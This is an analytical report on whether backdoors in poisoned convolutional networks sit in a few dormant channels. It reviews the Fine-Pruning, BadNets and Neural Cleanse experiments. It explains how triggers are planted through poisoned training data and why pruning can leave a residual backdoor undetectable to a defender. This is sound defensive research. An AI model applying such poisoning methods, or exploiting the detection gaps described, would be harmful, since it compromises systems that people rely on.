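# Dormant-neuron pruning as evidence that backdoors live in few convolutional channels

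## What is a dormant channel, and why would a backdoor use one?

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that someone has trained or written into the network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a face-recognition network with a backdoor might identify everyone correctly until a person puts on a particular pair of sunglasses, and then misidentify that person. Dormant-neuron pruning is a method for removing such behaviour without knowing the trigger. The defender runs ordinary inputs through the network, finds the internal units that respond least, and deletes them. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested this on three networks with backdoors, and the backdoors weakened or vanished. This may be evidence that a backdoor sits in a few units separate from those that do the network's ordinary work, but the strength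 of that evidence depends largely on what a "unit" is and what it means for one to be dormant.

### Channels and their activations

The networks in question are convolutional neural networks, which process an image in a sequence of layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each of them a small grid of numbers called weights. The filter slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. In symbols, a layer computes

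$$a = \phi(wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $w$ the weights, $b$ the bias, $\phi$ the function and $a$ the output, or activation. The next layer takes $a$ as its own input.

In these networks, $\phi$ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose the bias is −2. Where the weighted sum is 1.5, the total is −0.5, so the output is zero. Where the weighted sum is 5, the output is 3. The bias therefore acts as a threshold, and a filter can output exactly zero over most of an image and respond only where its pattern appears.

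A channel is the output map produced by applying one filter at every position. The small digit-recognition network in *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, has 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels in its first layer. Each filter fits in 24 × 24 positions on a 28 × 28 pixel image, so the layer produces 16 channels of 576 values each. A "neuron" should mean one of those values, but Liu and colleagues use "pruning a neuron" to mean deleting a whole channel, as do other pruning papers. The rest of this report uses "channel".

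A channel's average activation is the mean of its values over all positions and over some set of images. Liu and colleagues define a dormant neuron as one whose output is zero, but their procedure ranks channels by average activation on clean inputs and works up from the lowest. In practice, then, a dormant channel is one with a low rank, even if its output is never zero.

### Poisoning, triggers and two scores

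Most of the backdoors discussed here got into their networks through data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines broadly as an attack during the training stage. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images, gives them false labels, and mixes them in with the rest. Training then teaches the network to associate the trigger with those labels. A patch trigger is a small local pattern, such as a sticker, a few bright pixels or a pair of sunglasses. *BadNets*, which NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack, used patch triggers.

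Two numbers measure how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and it has to stay high or the victim will notice. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker wanted. For untargeted attacks, which aim only to cause errors, Liu and colleagues instead define it as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs. By this formula, a network in *BadNets* with 86.4% clean accuracy and 1.3% accuracy on triggered images has an attack success rate of about 98.5%.

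The untargeted formula counts every extra error as a success, even if a backdoor didn't cause it. A sticker on a traffic sign can cause errors just by covering part of the sign. In the same experiment, stickers lowered the accuracy of a network trained without a backdoor from 90% to 82%, which the formula would count as an attack success rate of nearly 9%.

### Three claims in one

To say that a backdoor lives in a few dormant channels is to make three claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the others.

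- The backdoor channels are quiet: their average activation on clean inputs is close to zero.
- They are separate: the network does not rely on them to classify clean inputs.
- They are few: they make up a small share of the layer.

Being quiet, separate or few doesn't guarantee the other two. A channel that responds only to one rare kind of road sign has a low average activation, so it is quiet, but it isn't separate because the network needs it to recognize that sign. A channel that responds to every clean image isn't quiet, but it is separate if later layers give its output almost no weight. A backdoor could also spread over 200 of a layer's 256 channels, all silent on clean images, and those channels would be quiet and separate but not few.

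### What Gu and colleagues saw

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who sends a network design to an outside company for training, then checks the returned weights for accuracy on clean images the company has never seen. A dishonest company would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the normal output when the trigger is present, but it can't change the customer's design. The existing layers must therefore detect the trigger as well as perform their ordinary function. Gu and colleagues investigated whether training on poisoned data would find weights that do both.

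Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. In one version of the attack, the network was trained to label every triggered digit as the next digit up, so that a 3 became a 4. The poisoned network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for an unpoisoned one, and failed to give the attacker's label on only 0.56% of triggered images. When Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters, some appeared to be dedicated to recognising the trigger. They took this as a sign that deeper layers would also encode the trigger in a small number of places.

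That evidence is a judgement based on pictures of 16 filters, and the task is very easy because the trigger never changes size or position and sits where clean images have nothing. Traffic signs were a harder case. The network was Faster-RCNN, which finds objects in a photograph and then classifies them, and it was trained on 8,612 images of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign.

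Gu and colleagues found no early filters dedicated to the trigger in these networks. They suggested that because the signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles, the network may build its trigger detector over several layers, combining edges and patches of colour into larger shapes as it does for everything else. But in a network with the yellow-square trigger and random false labels, they found three distinct groups of channels in the last convolutional layer, conv5, that stood out when they took the difference between average activations on clean and triggered images. They reported that these channels were active "if and only if the backdoor is present", and that the trigger did not affect the others.

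This map of average activations directly supports the claim that backdoor channels are quiet. It also gives some support to the claim that they are few, although the paper describes three groups without counting how many of the layer's 256 channels are in each. It is at best suggestive evidence that backdoor channels are separate, because it doesn't show what later layers do with each channel.

### Turning the channels up

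Gu and colleagues also ran a test that is more informative than the maps but gets less attention. They imagined a second victim who downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, keeping the convolutional layers unchanged and retraining the later, fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The backdoor partly survived. The Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones, while a Swedish network built from an American one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The conv5 channels that had fired for the trigger on American signs also fired for it on Swedish signs.

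If those channels carry the backdoor, making them respond more strongly should strengthen the backdoor. To test this, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the three groups in the American network by a factor $k$ and repeated the adaptation to Swedish signs for each value of $k$.

| $k$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with trigger (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
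| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

The prediction came true. Accuracy on triggered images fell by half between $k=1$ and $k=100$, and this is an intervention on the channels, so it is better evidence than any map that they have something to do with the misbehaviour. (It would be better still with a comparison in which some other channels got the same treatment. The paper has none.)

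But clean accuracy also fell at every step, by 15.5 points in total. This is hard to reconcile with the "if and only if", because a channel whose output is zero for every clean image, and stays zero after the change, cannot affect clean accuracy. Perhaps the three groups were never quite silent on clean images, and their small outputs grew with $k$. Or perhaps they were silent only because of the bias. In the earlier example, a weighted sum of 1.5 and a bias of −2 gave an output of zero, but multiplying the weights by 20 and leaving the bias alone gives 30 − 2 = 28. In either case, clean images were already producing some input to these channels. Past $k=50$, further amplification hurts performance on clean and triggered images about equally, so the gap between the two columns hardly changes. The channels seem to respond much more strongly to the trigger than to clean images, but not exclusively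 to the trigger.

### The spare-capacity argument

*BadNets* suggests near its end that one might look for sections of a network that are never active during validation and inspect them. Liu and colleagues, two of whom had also written *BadNets*, proposed deleting them. They reasoned that a network that keeps its clean accuracy while also learning to misbehave must have had spare capacity. The activation maps indicate that this capacity was in channels that clean images leave dormant and that the attack has taken over. Liu and colleagues made the same kind of map for a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network, and again saw channels that activated with the trigger. Removing the dormant channels should therefore remove the backdoor while preserving the network's ordinary function.

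A dormant channel would suit a backdoor because training can give it any effect without lowering clean accuracy. The next layer receives a weighted sum of all the channels, $w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots$, so if $a_2$ is zero on every clean image, $w_2$ can take any value without changing the network's answer on any of them.

Ordinary networks also have many units that are rarely active. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, measured how often each unit of VGG-16, a standard image classifier with no backdoor, produced a zero over 50,000 validation images. They found 631 units that did so more than 90% of the time, and the average in the last convolutional layer was 93.19%. They made networks smaller by deleting the units with the most zeros and retraining. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) spells out the assumption behind such work,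 which is that if a channel's activation is small, it is reasonable to suppose that the channel does not matter for the task. That paper treats mean activation as one criterion among several and proposes a different one.

The supposition is only roughly true. In the first round of trimming, Hu and colleagues removed 24 of the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer and 619 of the 4,096 units in the next layer. Before any retraining, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) dropped from 88.44% to 85.90%. Retraining raised it to 90.28%, above the original figure. The removed units had therefore contributed a little to accuracy, although the retrained network did not need them.

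The spare-capacity argument is weakest in assuming that the spare capacity is in the dormant channels. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines capacity more exactly, but for a learning problem rather than for particular channels. Its "memorisation capacity" is, roughly, the number of extra sets of inputs, irrelevant to the real data, to which a classifier of the given type can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying the real data correctly. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful poisoning attack exists if this capacity is at least one for the sets a trigger can produce, and that no attack can meet the paper's criteria if the capacity is zero.

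One of their examples closely resembles a dormant channel. Take a classifier that labels an input $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$, and suppose the clean inputs all lie in a subspace that leaves some directions of the input space unused. Let the trigger be a vector $\eta$ perpendicular to every clean input, and let $w^*$ be a correct set of weights lying in the clean subspace. The backdoor changes the weights to $w^* + c\eta$. On a clean input the new term adds $c\,\eta \cdot x = 0$, so no clean label changes. On the triggered input $x + \eta$ it adds $c\lVert\eta\rVert^2$, which determines the label if $c$ is large enough and has the right sign. The backdoor needs only one feature, the component along $\eta$, which is zero on clean data and separate from the features that classify it.

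Spare capacity can also exist without idle directions. Another of their examples uses functions on an interval that can switch between the two labels more often than the true labelling requires. The data cover the entire interval and no direction is idle, but the extra switches still give the class of functions room to memorise. The theorems describe what a type of classifier can fit, so they don't establish whether a trained convolutional network will store a backdoor in idle channels, busy ones, or both.

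Theory about training itself goes part of the way towards explaining why trigger detectors form. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a single artificial neuron,

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c,$$

which combines an ordinary linear classifier with a squared response along one direction $u$. They train it on two clouds of points after shifting a fraction $\pi$ of one cloud by a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and relabelling those points. If $u$ is fixed at right angles to the trigger, training sets $\beta$ to zero and the squared term drops out. If $u$ can adapt, the poisoned points draw it towards the trigger; with everything trained by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum. The result is a trigger detector, and clean accuracy changes only by an amount of order $\pi^2$.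 The detector also makes the attack cheaper. To poison a hundred times fewer examples with the same success, the attacker of a purely linear model needs a trigger ten times stronger, and the attacker of the adaptive one needs it only about three times stronger.

This is a reason to expect something in a poisoned network to be tuned to the trigger, but it is less useful for explaining dormancy. In the idealised case, where $u$ is fully aligned to a trigger unrelated to the classes, the squared feature averages 1 on clean data, in the model's own units, and 26 with a trigger five noise units strong. The detector responds much more strongly when the trigger is present, but it is still active on clean data, and it belongs to the same neuron that classifies the clean points.

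### The limits of averaged activation maps

The case for pruning began with averaged maps, so it shares their limitations. A channel can have a low average because it does nothing or because it is rarely active but important. A channel that outputs 10 at one position in a hundred and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.1, lower than a channel that always outputs 0.2. Such channels exist. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that deleting a single unit can severely damage accuracy on particular classes while hardly changing overall accuracy. A defender who checks only overall accuracy might delete one of these channels without noticing the damage.

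Averaging a channel's activation over positions weakens its response to a patch, which covers only a small part of the image, so channels can rank quite differently by average than by peak activation. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) measured peaks in a traffic-sign network with a small square as its trigger, and found that triggered images significantly raised the maximum activation in the last convolutional layer. Its defence therefore removes channels whose peaks exceed a threshold, which starts at the largest value seen on clean images, about 32.3, and is then lowered.

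Some backdoors would not activate a dormant channel. Liu and colleagues point out that a trigger could work by suppressing channels that clean images activate. It could also work through the strength of a response, since a ReLU can output any positive number and later layers may treat a strong activation differently from a moderate one. Both kinds of channel would have activations well above zero on average on clean data, so pruning the most dormant channels first would remove them among the last.

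Comparing each image with and without the trigger would solve part of this problem. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses that difference, the trigger-activated change, as its ideal measure of how much each neuron contributes to an attack. Calculating it requires the trigger, which the defender normally does not have. Gu and colleagues could subtract one activation map from the other because they had planted the backdoor themselves. A defender with only clean images can't produce the triggered map, and in the clean map a channel that responds only to the trigger looks the same as one that never activates.

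## How does pruning dormant channels work, and what fraction had to go?

Dormant-channel pruning removes the channels that respond least to clean images, which will include the backdoor channels if those are also dormant on clean images. The defender needs only clean images, and deletes channels starting with the least active for as long as the network still classifies clean images well. Liu and colleagues tried this on three networks. It worked to varying degrees, but in every case the attack collapsed only after more than two-thirds of the layer's channels were gone.

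### The procedure

Like the customer in *BadNets*, the defender has the trained weights and a validation set of labelled clean inputs. She does the following.

1. Run every validation input through the network and record the output of each channel in the chosen layer.
2. Average each channel's output over all positions and all inputs, and rank the channels from lowest to highest.
3. Delete the lowest-ranked channel that remains.
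4. Measure clean accuracy again.
5. If accuracy is still above a limit chosen in advance, go back to step 3. Otherwise stop.

Pruning a channel removes its filter and the weights that the next layer applies to its output. This has the same effect as setting the channel's output to zero for every input, so pruning a channel that already outputs zero for an image doesn't change the network's output for that image.

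The defender has to rank the channels only once. All the channels in a layer take their input from the layer before, so deleting one leaves the activations of the others exactly as they were. (This would not hold if she pruned several layers together, because deleting a channel in an early layer alters the input to everything after it.)

None of these steps involves training. The defender only runs the network forwards on clean inputs, as she would to use it, so the procedure takes little compute. By comparison, training AlexNet, one of the three networks, from scratch can take more than six days. Fine-pruning does retrain the network, but in a separate stage after pruning.

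The procedure does not specify the limit in step 5. Liu and colleagues assume that the customer will deploy a network only if its accuracy is satisfactory, for instance if it reaches a level written into her agreement with the training company. That level would be one natural choice, but it would depend on how much accuracy she can tolerate losing and have no particular connection to the backdoor.

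### Why only the last convolutional layer

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network. They chose it because later layers sparsely encode the features that earlier layers find, so deleting channels there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour.

A channel in the first layer might respond to edges, which occur in practically every image with or without a trigger, so it is unlikely to be dormant. A channel in the last layer is more likely to respond to one particular combination of shapes and to stay at zero for most images. This fits the traffic-sign networks in *BadNets*, where the trigger stood out in conv5 but not in the early layers. The fully connected layers also receive the image only through the last convolutional layer, so a trigger's signal has to pass through that layer to change the answer.

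This choice limits what a successful pruning can show. Suppose the network detects a yellow square in stages, with early channels for yellow patches and corners and a conv5 channel that combines them. Deleting the conv5 channel cuts off the detector's output but leaves its earlier stages intact. The experiment is therefore evidence about which channels of one layer pass on the trigger's signal. The attack would stop working whether the earlier stages were shared with ordinary image recognition or entirely separate from it.

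*Neural Cleanse* (2019) provides some independent evidence that the choice of layer matters. Its defence reconstructs an approximate trigger, then deletes the units whose activations differ most between clean and triggered images. That ranking is quite unlike a ranking by clean activation, but the paper reports results for two layers. Pruning the second-to-last layer of a face-recognition network reduced attack success to 1.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. The paper attributes this drop to the layer having only 160 outputs, with those used for clean images and those used for the backdoor heavily mixed. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought attack success below 1% in all four networks with backdoors from poisoned training data, and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8% in each. A defender with only clean images can't compare layers in this way, because measuring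 attack success requires a reconstructed trigger.

In one of the three networks, the face-recognition model DeepID, the pruned layer is "last" only in the sense that it is the last convolutional layer the whole signal passes through. *Deep Learning Face Representation from Predicting 10,000 Classes* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) introduced the design, which has four convolutional layers. Its last hidden layer draws on both the third and the fourth, because repeated shrinking of the image leaves the fourth with too few units to carry all the information. Liu and colleagues describe their version as three shared convolutional layers followed by two parallel branches, and they pruned the third layer, conv3. Deleting one of its channels therefore removes that channel's contribution to both branches.

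### The three test cases

All three attacks came from earlier papers, and Liu and colleagues rebuilt each one before trying to remove it.

For the face-recognition attack, they trained DeepID on a collection of YouTube faces with 100 images of each of 1,283 people, keeping 10% for testing. They chose 180 of these people at random, superimposed a particular pair of sunglasses on their images, and labelled the results as a single target person. The network should then identify anyone wearing the sunglasses as the target. In the paper's example, it identifies Mark Wahlberg in sunglasses as the actor A.J. Cook.

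The second case is a speech recognition network that identifies spoken digits from 0 to 9. It uses AlexNet, an image classifier, so each recording is first turned into a spectrogram, a picture of how much sound there is at each frequency over time. The trigger is a specific noise pattern added to the recording, and the attacker wants the network to report the next digit up, with 9 wrapping round to 0. Liu and colleagues trained the network on 3,000 clean recordings and 300 with the trigger and false labels.

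The third case is the traffic-sign attack from *BadNets*, which uses a Faster-RCNN network and a Post-it note on the sign as the trigger. For each of 6,889 training images, Liu and colleagues added a copy with the trigger and a randomly chosen wrong label, so half of the final training set was poisoned. The attack is untargeted, so it succeeds if the network classifies the sign as either of the two wrong kinds out of three.

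| | Faces | Spoken digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | DeepID | AlexNet | Faster-RCNN |
| Trigger | Sunglasses | Noise pattern | Post-it note |
| Number of classes | 1,283 | 10 | 3 |
| Answer the attacker wants | One chosen person | The next digit | Any wrong class |
| Layer pruned | conv3 | conv5 | conv5 |
| Clean accuracy before pruning | 97.8% | 99% | 85% |
| Attack success before pruning | 100% | 77% | 99.2% |

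The speech attack was the weakest before pruning, failing to produce the attacker's label on nearly a quarter of the triggered recordings.

These cases differ in their data, their triggers and what the attacker wants, but less in how the backdoor got into the network. In the original speech attack, the attacker had no access to the training data and could only modify a finished network. Liu and colleagues reproduced it by poisoning the training set and retraining, so all three backdoors they tested came from poisoned data. All three networks are also convolutional networks with ReLUs. Veldanda and Garg (2020) objected in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* that the finding rested on a single set of training settings.

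### Between 68% and 82% of the layer

Attack success dropped sharply, rather than declining steadily, once enough channels had been deleted. Liu and colleagues found that this drop came after 68% to 82% of the layer's channels were gone, depending on the network. Clean accuracy at that point was still close to its original value.

The conv5 layers of AlexNet and the *BadNets* sign network each have 256 channels. In a layer of that width, these percentages correspond to deleting between 174 and 210 channels and keeping between 46 and 82.

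The face network was much narrower. The version of DeepID in *Neural Cleanse* has 60 channels in conv3. It has the same arrangement of branches and identifies the same number of people, so it is probably a good guide to the 2018 network. With 60 channels, the range corresponds to deleting 41 to 49 and keeping 11 to 19. (Each remaining channel is a map with values at many positions, so the later layers still receive many more than 19 numbers.)

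Liu and colleagues point out that earlier work on pruning for efficiency had also found that a network can lose this much of a layer and still work. Two of their networks also had easy tasks, which may be part of the reason. AlexNet, for example, became famous for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, but here it had to tell apart only ten spoken digits.

The 68–82% figure includes every channel that ranked below the point of collapse, including any unrelated to the trigger. It therefore doesn't measure the size of the backdoor, and it can't by itself show whether the backdoor channels are few.

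### What was left when the defender stopped

Only someone who can test the network with the trigger can see when the attack collapses. A defender without the trigger stops pruning when clean accuracy has fallen too far, so how well the attack works at that point matters more in practice. Liu and colleagues reported the results for a defender who stops once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 4%.

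| | Attack success before | Attack success after | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 0% | 99 |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 64 |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% | 63 |

(The starting figures for faces and signs are a point or so lower here than in the paper's description of the attacks.)

The paper describes the pruned networks as "immune to backdoor attacks", which is fair for the faces but generous for the digits and signs. The digit and sign figures fell by almost the same number of points, and the sign figure ended higher mainly because it started 21 points higher. Even so, the two can't be safely compared, because the sign column measures something different.

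The untargeted formula used for signs counts every additional error on a triggered sign, while the face and digit scores count only one particular wrong label. Suppose each pruned network made some errors on triggered inputs that were unrelated to the backdoor and spread evenly over the wrong labels. About one in 1,282 of these errors would count as a success for the attacker in the face network, compared with one in nine in the digit network and all of them in the sign network. The same rate of these errors would therefore leave the face score near zero but raise the sign score considerably.

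The sign result is easier to judge when converted back to accuracy. Before pruning, the network classified 85% of clean signs correctly and, by the formula, less than 1% of signs with a Post-it note. If clean accuracy was about 81% when the defender stopped, an attack success rate of 35% means the network classified about 53% of the signs with notes correctly. Blind guessing among three classes would be right a third of the time, for an attack success rate of nearly 60%. The pruned network therefore read signs with notes better than chance, although it was still 28 points less accurate on them than on clean signs.

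Some of those 28 points may not be due to the backdoor. In *BadNets*, the network without a backdoor lost 8 points to stickers. If the Post-it notes did as much damage, about 20 points would remain to be explained by the backdoor or by some interaction between the notes and the pruning. An honestly trained sign network, pruned by the same amount and tested on the same images with notes, would have been a useful comparison. Without it, we can tell from the 35% that pruning greatly weakened the attack, but not how much of the backdoor survived.

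The 13% for spoken digits is smaller, but it is arguably clearer evidence that part of the backdoor still worked after clean accuracy had fallen by 4%. If the pruned network had misclassified every triggered recording and spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong digits, it would have chosen the attacker's digit only 11% of the time. Errors are rarely spread evenly, so the higher score isn't proof, but a partly working backdoor is the simplest explanation.

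The face result is also incomplete. An attack success rate of 0% means that the network no longer misidentified people in the sunglasses as the target, but not that it identified them correctly. It could have labelled them all as some third person and had the same score. For the two targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues report accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, but not accuracy on triggered inputs.

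A 4% loss of clean accuracy is not trivial either. If this means four percentage points, it is about 513 of the 12,830 test images in the face experiment. With ten test images per person, the model could fail to recognise 51 of the 1,283 people in any image while everyone else is unaffected. The loss could also be spread thinly over everyone, and overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases.

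### The three phases

Liu and colleagues saw pruning go through roughly the same three phases in all three networks. The first deletions remove channels that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, so clean accuracy and attack success don't change. The next deletions remove channels that the trigger activates and clean inputs do not, so attack success falls while clean accuracy holds. The last deletions remove channels that clean inputs use, so clean accuracy falls and the defender stops.

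In a made-up example, a layer has eight channels, labeled A to H from lowest to highest average output on clean images. The defender deletes them in that order, starting with A.

| Channel deleted | Average on clean images | Average on triggered images | Clean accuracy afterwards | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 98% | 99% |
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 99% |
| B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 99% |
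| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% | 99% |
| D | 0.02 | 1.90 | 98% | 55% |
| E | 0.03 | 2.40 | 98% | 1% |
| F | 0.40 | 0.40 | 96% | 1% |
| G | 0.90 | 0.80 | 88% | 1% |

Channels A to C make up the first phase, D and E the second, and F and G the third. If clean accuracy can fall by at most four points, the defender stops after deleting G and keeps H.

Pruning the real networks reduced attack success before it reduced clean accuracy, which supports the claim that the backdoor channels are quiet. The networks also still mostly worked on clean inputs without these channels, which is more direct evidence that the channels are separate than any activation map could provide. The support is strongest for the face network, where the attack disappeared completely within the 4% limit.

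The order of the first two phases is harder to explain than it looks, because the defender ranks channels using only clean inputs. On those inputs, a channel that nothing activates and a channel that only the trigger activates both average zero. If the backdoor channels were completely inactive on clean inputs, they would tie with the unused ones, and the defender would delete the two kinds in no particular order, removing some backdoor channels early. Yet the attack survived until at least 68% of the layer was gone.

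There are at least two ways this could happen. The backdoor channels might respond very slightly to clean inputs, as D and E do in the invented example, and so rank just above the truly unused channels. The amplification test in *BadNets* fits this explanation, since turning up the channels that fired for the trigger also lowered clean accuracy. Alternatively, the backdoor might have redundant channels, so that the attack fails only when the last few are removed. The first phase would then already remove some backdoor channels, contrary to the paper's description. A plot of attack success against the number of channels removed looks much the same under either explanation.

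### Why the defender can't see the second phase end

In the invented example, the defender sees only the two columns about clean images. Clean accuracy is 98% after she deletes C, when the attack still works fully, and 98% after she deletes E, when the attack is gone. If she stopped after C out of caution, she would have deleted three-eighths of the layer without weakening the attack, and she couldn't tell this from her measurements. In all three real networks, even a defender who deleted half of the layer would have stopped before the attack collapsed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a defender cannot determine the point of collapse, since she doesn't know the backdoor.

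She doesn't need to see it if the phases are as distinct as in the table. She can keep pruning until clean accuracy starts to fall, and by then she will have removed all the less active channels, including all of the backdoor's. This stopping rule assumes that no backdoor channel is more active on clean inputs than the channels whose loss first hurts accuracy.

Suppose instead that channel E had an average of 1.00 on clean images. The defender would delete A, B, C and D, then F and G, and stop when accuracy fell to 88%. Channel E would remain, and the attack would still succeed about 55% of the time. She would have recorded clean accuracies of 98, 98, 98, 98, 96 and 88%, compared with 98, 98, 98, 98, 98, 96 and 88% in the original example. She could not tell from the new sequence that the backdoor was still there. The leftover 13% in the speech network could have arisen this way.

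An honestly trained network would produce the same kind of record. It would also have unused channels at the bottom of the ranking and useful ones further up, so clean accuracy would stay level for a while and then drop. The defender therefore can't tell from this procedure whether there was a backdoor to remove, let alone whether she has removed it.

Liu and colleagues could report what a 4% limit achieves because they had the triggers, which let them plot attack success alongside clean accuracy. They don't derive the 4% from anything a defender could measure. A defender with an unfamiliar network has no such plot, and the same limit that eliminated the attack on faces left more than a third of the measured attack success on signs.

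## Does removing most of a layer show that few channels carry the backdoor?

Liu and colleagues' attacks collapsed after 68–82% of the channels had been pruned. That percentage gives the position in the pruning order at which the attack failed, not the number of channels the backdoor used. If an attack collapses at 68% in a layer of 256 channels, the backdoor may have used only the 174th channel pruned, or all 174 channels pruned up to that point.

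The backdoor may even have used some of the channels that remain. Its collapse shows only that these channels can't produce the attacker's label without the deleted ones. A backdoor that needed two signals at once, one from a quiet channel and one from a busy channel, would fail as soon as the defender deleted the quiet one.

### Two layers with the same threshold

Two hypothetical layers have 100 channels each. In the sparse layer, 60 channels never activate, 8 activate only on the trigger, and clean images use the other 32. In the crowded layer, 68 channels activate only on the trigger, and clean images use the other 32. If the trigger-only channels have tiny outputs on clean images, they rank just above any unused channels and below those that clean images use. Deleting the 68 lowest-ranked channels then removes the whole backdoor from either layer without touching a channel that clean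 images need.

How the attack's success rate falls as channels are removed depends on how the channels combine. Suppose each trigger-only channel adds a fixed number of points to the attacker's label, and the attack succeeds on an image if these points exceed the correct label's lead. Across images, the leads are spread evenly between 0 and 80 points. The trigger-only channels add 80 points in total in both layers, with 8 channels adding 10 points each in the sparse layer and 68 adding about 1.2 each in the crowded layer.

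If each of the crowded layer's 68 channels instead added the full 10 points, their total would be 680, and any 8 of them would be enough for the attack to work. The last column shows this redundant layer.

| Channels deleted | Attack success, sparse layer | Attack success, crowded layer | Attack success, redundant layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 34 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 60 | 100% | 12% | 100% |
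| 64 | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 68 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Attack success reaches zero at the same point in the sparse and crowded layers, but it starts to fall after 60 deletions in the sparse layer and immediately in the crowded one. Someone who had the trigger could use this difference to tell the two layers apart. They could not tell the sparse layer from the redundant one, which has more than eight times as many backdoor channels but exactly the same curve.

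Liu and colleagues report that the backdoor's success rate fell sharply once they had pruned enough channels. This counts against a backdoor spread thinly over many weak channels, but it fits equally well with a layer where only a few channels carry the backdoor and one where many channels carry it redundantly.

An early decline in attack success would also be ambiguous. If the 8 channels in the sparse layer were exactly silent on clean images, the defender would delete them and the 60 unused ones in arbitrary order. On average, attack success would then fall linearly from the first deletion and reach 50% after 34 deletions, as in the crowded layer.

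### Why the drop can look sudden

Attack success depends only on which label scores highest, so a gradual loss of the trigger's signal can look abrupt. Suppose that, without the trigger, the correct label leads the attacker's label by 35 points on every image. As the defender deletes trigger-only channels from the sparse layer, the points the trigger adds to the attacker's label fall from 80 to 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30. The attack works on every image at 40 points and on none at 30, so a single deletion takes attack success from 100% to zero. On a plot, the 65th channel would appear to be the backdoor, although it supplied only an eighth of the signal.

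A graded score would avoid this. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses one to define a backdoor channel. The score is based on the network's loss on triggered images, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. A channel counts as a backdoor channel if deleting it alone lowers this loss by more than a chosen amount. The loss can fall as the backdoor's effect weakens, even when the top label stays the same.

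However, deleting one channel at a time works badly when channels can replace each other. In the redundant layer, removing any one channel reduces the signal from 680 points to 670, and the loss would hardly change. With all but the smallest cut-offs, no channel would meet the definition, even though the layer has 68 backdoor channels. Zheng and colleagues assume that an infected network has at least one channel that meets the definition, and that such channels are a small minority in each layer. They don't use the definition to count them.

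### What a low average leaves out

Zheng and colleagues also give a reason not to equate backdoor channels with silent ones. In a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on poisoned data, they recorded each channel's highest value on each image before the ReLU, since the ReLU would hide any differences among negative values. In ordinary channels, these peaks had nearly the same distribution with and without the trigger, but in a typical backdoor channel the two distributions were far apart. The gap between the distributions identifies the channel, so a backdoor channel could respond moderately to every clean image and still stand out.

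Before the collapse, the defender may also delete channels that serve one rare class, and a count based on the rank would include them among the backdoor's channels. How much this matters depends on the network. In the face network, each of the 1,283 people supplies the same number of images, so losing a channel that served only one person would lower clean accuracy by at most 0.08 points. Losing thirty such channels would lower it by at most 2.3 points, which is within the 4% limit. However, with perhaps 60 channels for all those people, few can be that specialised. In the speech network, each digit makes up about a tenth of the recordings, so losing a channel that was essential to one digit could lower accuracy by nearly ten points, which the defender would notice. The problem there only affects channels for rarer inputs, such as one speaker's way of saying "seven".

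### One layer out of several

The number of backdoor channels in the last convolutional layer may differ from the number in other layers. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) used the size of the weights between channels in neighbouring layers to measure how strongly they connect. Backdoor channels tended to connect strongly to backdoor channels in the previous layer, while clean channels connected to them very weakly. This suggests that the backdoor follows a path through the network, which may include more channels in some layers than in others.

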